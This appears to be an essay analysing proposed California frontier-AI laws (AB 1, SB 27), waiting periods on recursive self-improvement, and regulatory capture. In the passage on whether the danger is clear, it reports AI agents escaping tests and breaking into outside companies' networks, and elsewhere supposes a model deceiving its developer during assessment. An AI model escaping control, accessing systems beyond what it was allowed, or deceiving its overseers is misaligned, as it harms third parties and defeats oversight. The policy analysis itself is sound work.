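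SB 53's definition of a frontier developer is not limited to American companies, but California's Attorney General would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no staff or property in the United States. Victims would also struggle to collect damages, though they might be able to sue an American business that had used the foreign model. An engineer in Hangzhou who reported a danger to California's government could not count on a Californian court for protection. Certification may reach foreign developers more easily than law does, because an American customer can demand a certificate from a supplier anywhere.

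Models that anyone can download are even harder to regulate, because once people have copied a model onto their own computers, its developer cannot recall it, even under a court order. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that countless such models were already available and that many came from overseas. "We don't fully understand how these models behave or what risks they pose", he said.

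Binding domestic rules, like voluntary commitments, have little effect on models built and used abroad. In practice, neither a mandatory California safety standard nor a federal licence would apply to a model that a Chinese company trained and used only in China. The US government could try to keep the company's products out of the American market, but a loss of control might begin during internal use abroad and spread over the internet. This limit is therefore a poor reason to prefer voluntary rules to binding ones. It gives some support to the optimists' fear that strict rules would hold back only the companies that obey them, but a state such as California, where several leading developers are based, can still do a great deal about the models built there.

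Reaching the remaining developers would take agreements between governments. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, which could help if an AI agent escaped from one country into the other's networks. The channel would not set safety rules for developers in either country, and Trump made clear that he did not want to cooperate much further, saying "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

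## Whether stronger rules would be premature

On 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, lawmakers introduced two bills that go beyond light-touch rules. AB 1 would let state officials give orders to frontier developers in an emergency, and SB 27 would limit how fast those companies could use AI to build better AI. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, both support new measures.

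Someone who calls these bills premature may mean that the danger is not yet clear enough, that officials do not know how to write useful rules, that early mistakes would be hard to undo, or that the rules' drawbacks would outweigh their benefits. The same rule may be open to one of these objections but not another.

### What the California bills would add

Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1 to strengthen SB 53. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) gives the main reason. It is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the Hugging Face breach, met SB 53's threshold for a report, so the public has learned about loss of control mostly from the companies themselves. Under AB 1:

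- Developers would have to report incidents like those of summer 2026 within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
- They would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- The state would assign embedded evaluators to large developers.
- The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, for example to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about one.
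- Whistleblowers would get stronger protection.

Officials could also halt a model's training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. In *RTFB*, an analysis of both bills, Mowshowitz (2026) describes AB 1 as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". AB 1 would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk in its own right.

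AB 1 would also change which companies the law covers. It would lower the training threshold to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the present figure, and define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Unlike SB 53's revenue test, this spending test would cover a well-funded start-up that trains a powerful model and sells nothing. It is also close to the test that Dean Ball has recommended.

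State senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, deals with the pace of development. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would cap the share of computing power a company could devote to recursive self-improvement. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others, and the Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving companies, which he did not name. They would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power, and independent evaluators would verify the figures.

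Mowshowitz notes that SB 27 would also set minimum spending on safety and security, and might allow absolute limits on how far capabilities advance. Another bill introduced that day would go further, with what KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes as a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

The table sets the main provisions beside the gaps they would address.

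| Gap in the present rules | Proposed addition | What officials would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of control that hurts nobody may go unreported | AB 1's wider definition of an incident | Little beyond whether it happened |
| A company may assess an internal model late or superficially | AB 1's assessment before internal use | Whether the assessment is good enough |
| A developer can choose its own auditor | AB 1's state-assigned evaluators | Who is competent |
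| No state official can stop a model | AB 1's emergency orders | When an emergency exists |
| A new model can help build its successors before outsiders know about it | SB 27's waiting period and computing cap | Which models and which work count |

None of these would provide a reliable test for misalignment. If a model had deceived its developer, the assessment before internal use might be as reassuring as the company's own reports are now. But an evaluator would have a better chance of noticing a problem, and the waiting period would give people more time to look for one.

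### Amodei's waiting period

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed similar measures in the second of his essays on pacing the frontier. He called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. He would also let government block risky training, and would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement as one of the plan's five principles.

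A fixed wait slows fast progress much more than slow progress. If a company needs its newest model to build the next one, and the wait is added to the time each model takes, then the proportional delay is larger when models take less time to build.

| Time to build a model | Models a year with no wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 days | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 105 days | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
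| 45 days | 8.1 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

The wait removes between a fifth and a third of the year's progress at the slowest pace, and more than half at the fastest. This is useful because legislators can write the rule without knowing how fast AI will improve. If the optimists are right and progress slows down, the rule removes less of it.

A 90-day wait would also keep an internal model from helping to build successors before California's officials first read about it, which can take up to 90 days. Without the wait, the model may already have helped to build several by then.

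The table probably exaggerates the slowdown, since researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. A company might also avoid the wait by taking many small steps, none of which produced a "much stronger" model. Legislators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed its wait, but they would still need to decide how to measure strength.

### Whether the danger is clear enough

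Some of the danger is now clear. AI agents have escaped from tests and broken into the systems of companies that had no part in those tests. Focal News reports that OpenAI has acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks. We don't know how serious those incidents were, but California still seems to have grounds for a better reporting rule.

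The state can respond in other ways. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta has sued OpenAI, alleging that the company failed to secure and monitor its models during testing. The suit supports Ball's view that existing law covers this kind of accident. Bonta filed it in November, about four months after the breach, so it also shows the delay in relying on courts.

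Evidence about the worst cases is much weaker. The 2026 incidents were deviations, and experts' estimates of the probability of a catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Becker's argument for SB 27 depends on an "explosive growth in capabilities" that people could not control, which has not happened yet. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, which is part of why he wants companies to slow down. But some of the recent acceleration may come from delayed gains that will soon run out.

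That disagreement should become easier to settle during 2027. If progress slows towards its earlier rate even as AI does more of the research, the case for a speed limit will look weaker. If each generation of AI arrives sooner than the last, officials may have little time left to introduce one. This is the evidence dilemma again. SB 27's monthly reports would help with it even if legislators removed the limits.

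Mowshowitz now supports SB 27 because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. He would not have endorsed a bill like it a year earlier, because he would have worried that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. Someone who thinks recursive self-improvement is ten years away could share that worry and reasonably oppose the bill.

### Whether officials can write useful rules

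Optimists can cite SB 53 as a clear example of a drafting mistake. Legislators defined a critical safety incident in 2025, and within a year it was unclear whether the definition covered the most prominent loss of control so far. But the definition was part of a disclosure rule, the kind of rule optimists support. If drafting mistakes are a reason to avoid rules, they are a reason to avoid light ones too. This mistake also didn't impose a heavy duty on companies; it left them unsure what their duty was.

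SB 27 is harder to draft. Its monthly reports would separate the computing power used for reducing risk, for research and development, and for serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Many experiments belong in more than one category. Training a model to follow instructions more closely may make it both safer and easier to sell, and a company near its cap would have a strong incentive to classify that work as safety.

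A cap on the share of computing power used for AI research can also fail to limit the total used. Suppose a company has one million chips and may use 30 per cent of them, or 300,000, for research. If it buys another million, it can use 600,000. Officials would have to cut the cap to 15 per cent to hold research use at 300,000 chips, and better algorithms might still speed up the work. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, supports other parts of the bill but worries about fractional caps, according to Mowshowitz.

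The companies have not solved these problems for legislators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a federal framework proposed by OpenAI and found that the measurement methods, the thresholds and the bodies that would assess companies were underspecified. Most of what would make the system work "has yet to be built", and policymakers would have to build much of it.

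The objection is therefore serious for computing caps and for any rule that asks officials to decide whether a model is safe. It is much weaker against a duty to report an escape within 24 hours. A waiting period falls in between, because it is easy to check whether 90 days have passed, but someone must still decide which models have to wait.

### The federal restrictions of June 2026

The optimists' best evidence is that officials in Washington used strong powers under light-touch rules. The June 2026 executive order made testing before release voluntary, yet officials were already limiting access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview that month. By August, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, they were regularly blocking the release of frontier models.

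Ball had objected in June that the scheme was really an approval regime in which nobody knew how to get a model cleared. It was licensing without clear criteria, whereas a company seeking an ordinary licence can read the standard, submit evidence that it complies and challenge a refusal.

Most of these faults came from the lack of a law. The Institute for Law & AI criticised the use of legal powers "not designed with anything like frontier AI systems in mind" and the lack of due process for the company affected, and called for legislation as soon as possible. A statute could require published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. SB 27 has some protection of this kind, because it would require officials to make regulatory findings and review less burdensome options before imposing a limit, according to Data Governance Signal.

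But a statute would not make officials more expert. If federal officials struggled to judge new models, a state emergency office might do no better, and a vague legal test such as "acceptable risk" could still leave companies unsure what is allowed. The June restrictions show that improvised powers work badly, but they provide little evidence about carefully designed powers, which no American government has yet tried on frontier AI.

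### Whether early mistakes could be undone

SB 1047's definition of a covered model shows how quickly a rule can become outdated. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after Newsom vetoed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that California would have needed a new bill to change that threshold, whereas a regulator could have updated it much faster.

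AB 1, which would amend SB 53, bears on the same worry. SB 53's training threshold took effect in January 2026, and by December legislators were already proposing to lower it and to replace the revenue test. So a state can at least reopen its definitions quickly. But AB 1 would make the law stricter, so it doesn't show that legislators would loosen a rule that proved unnecessary once an agency and a group of professional evaluators depended on it.

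Legislators could reduce that risk by giving a strict rule an expiry date. If a waiting period lapsed after two years, its supporters would have to show that it had worked to get it renewed. SB 27's quarterly reviews are more flexible, but they leave the decision to the office whose powers are under review.

Delay can also be hard to reverse. Winter and Bullock argue that a government needs years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design lawful powers. If it starts only when the danger is unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. A mistaken reporting rule would waste money until the government repealed it, whereas the government could not go back and hire the experts after a strict loss of control.

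### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock propose radical optionality, a strategy between strict rules and waiting. The government would avoid overregulation for now while building its capacity to regulate well later. They assume that AI may bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what form it will take, that government will have to oversee such a technology at some point, and that the institutions to do so will take years to build.

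They reject both simpler positions. To them, a purely hands-off approach seems to assume that AI will stay fairly weak, because few people would leave private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market. But they also think governments are bad at predicting technology. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost at once. They also blame the overregulation of nuclear power for many deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear energy could have prevented.

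Winter and Bullock's programme includes public disclosure, confidential reports to government, whistleblower protection, more testing, and audits. Auditors would check both whether a company's plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. Winter and Bullock also support "if-then" commitments, which are rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, a legislature could pass a speed limit now that would take effect only if independent evaluators found that AI was doing most of the research at a leading company.

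The strategy is radical because it would have governments spend almost without limit on preparation. Winter and Bullock argue that even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted could be worth it. This works for expert staff and secure computers, which do little harm if nobody needs them, but less well for legal powers. An agency with the power to act quickly in an emergency could also use that power for a bad reason, and Ball fears that interest groups would capture the agency. Winter and Bullock accept that it is reasonable to worry about unaccountable officials, and they suggest narrow powers with political oversight.

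Much of AB 1 fits their programme, although they would put detailed reporting at the federal level because most states can't process sensitive information securely. SB 27 fits less well, because limits on computing power would impose more than the "negligible burdens" they have in mind. Still, they wrote that a substantive response could become necessary if transformative AI were imminent and serious risks were appearing. Supporters and opponents of SB 27 disagree about whether California has reached that point.

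In April, they warned that a government without enough capacity might regulate harshly and clumsily once it realised what was happening. The federal restrictions that followed two months later support this prediction.

### Whether the cost exceeds the gain

Reporting rules require little work. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration and later abandoned would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. Embedded evaluators cost more, and Becker has said that the cost of independent evaluation under SB 27 is still undetermined. But the companies covered would be among the industry's biggest spenders.

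Amodei wants to slow AI down, even though he expects it to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later. If his forecast is right, some people will die because of a delay of even two or three months.

If a year of AI progress is worth $1 trillion to society, a rule that delays it once by 75 days costs about $205 billion. To justify that cost, the rule would have to reduce the probability of a $500 billion accident by 41 percentage points, which is implausible. For a catastrophe that did $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year of the world's economic output, a reduction of 0.2 percentage points would be enough.

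The case for a speed limit therefore depends on the worst cases, because events like the Hugging Face breach, or even much larger accidents, can't easily justify one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1 per cent if AI progressed rapidly and 0.08 per cent if it progressed slowly. If that catastrophe did $100 trillion of damage, the delay would be worth its cost under rapid progress if it removed about a fifth of the risk. Under slow progress, it would not be worth its cost even if it removed all the risk. Many people would value so many lives at far more than $100 trillion, which would make the delay easier to justify.

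The calculation leaves out competition, which can count both against stronger rules and for them. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in democracies would reduce the overall danger, because authoritarian states would carry on. If a country leads its rivals by only a few months, repeated waits could use up the lead. Within California, though, a company that has to wait loses less if a common rule makes its competitors wait as well. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke in support of SB 27, said that companies neglect basic safety practices because they are "not willing to risk falling behind", according to White.

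### The charge of regulatory capture

Some opponents think the stricter proposals would mainly benefit the companies that support them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, for example through rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

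Some people who don't want light rules are also suspicious of Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks an unregulated race will produce the worst outcomes, but he asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. The leader keeps its place if every company slows by the same amount.

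Mowshowitz replies that the California bills place meaningful restrictions only on frontier companies, so they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This is a good answer to the usual complaint that rules hurt small rivals. If SB 27 covers only the five fastest companies, a sixth could catch up while they wait. The answer is less complete for AB 1, because its lower training threshold would bring more developers under its lighter duties.

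The bills' sponsors also make capture look less likely. They include Encode, whose general counsel had rejected OpenAI's reading of its own safety framework, and Bonta, who had sued OpenAI weeks before. Several OpenAI employees have praised one or both bills, but they were not speaking for the company.

Amodei's plan is more open to Sacks's charge because it comes from a company it would regulate. His motives don't determine whether a waiting period would work, but they are a good reason to have someone else write the details. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's federal framework specified the override of other AI laws in far more detail than the measurements and assessors the rest of the framework depended on.

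AB 1 would have the state assign evaluators instead of letting companies choose them. California would still have to find those evaluators, and few organisations can assess a frontier model. Most of those that can already rely on the developers for access.
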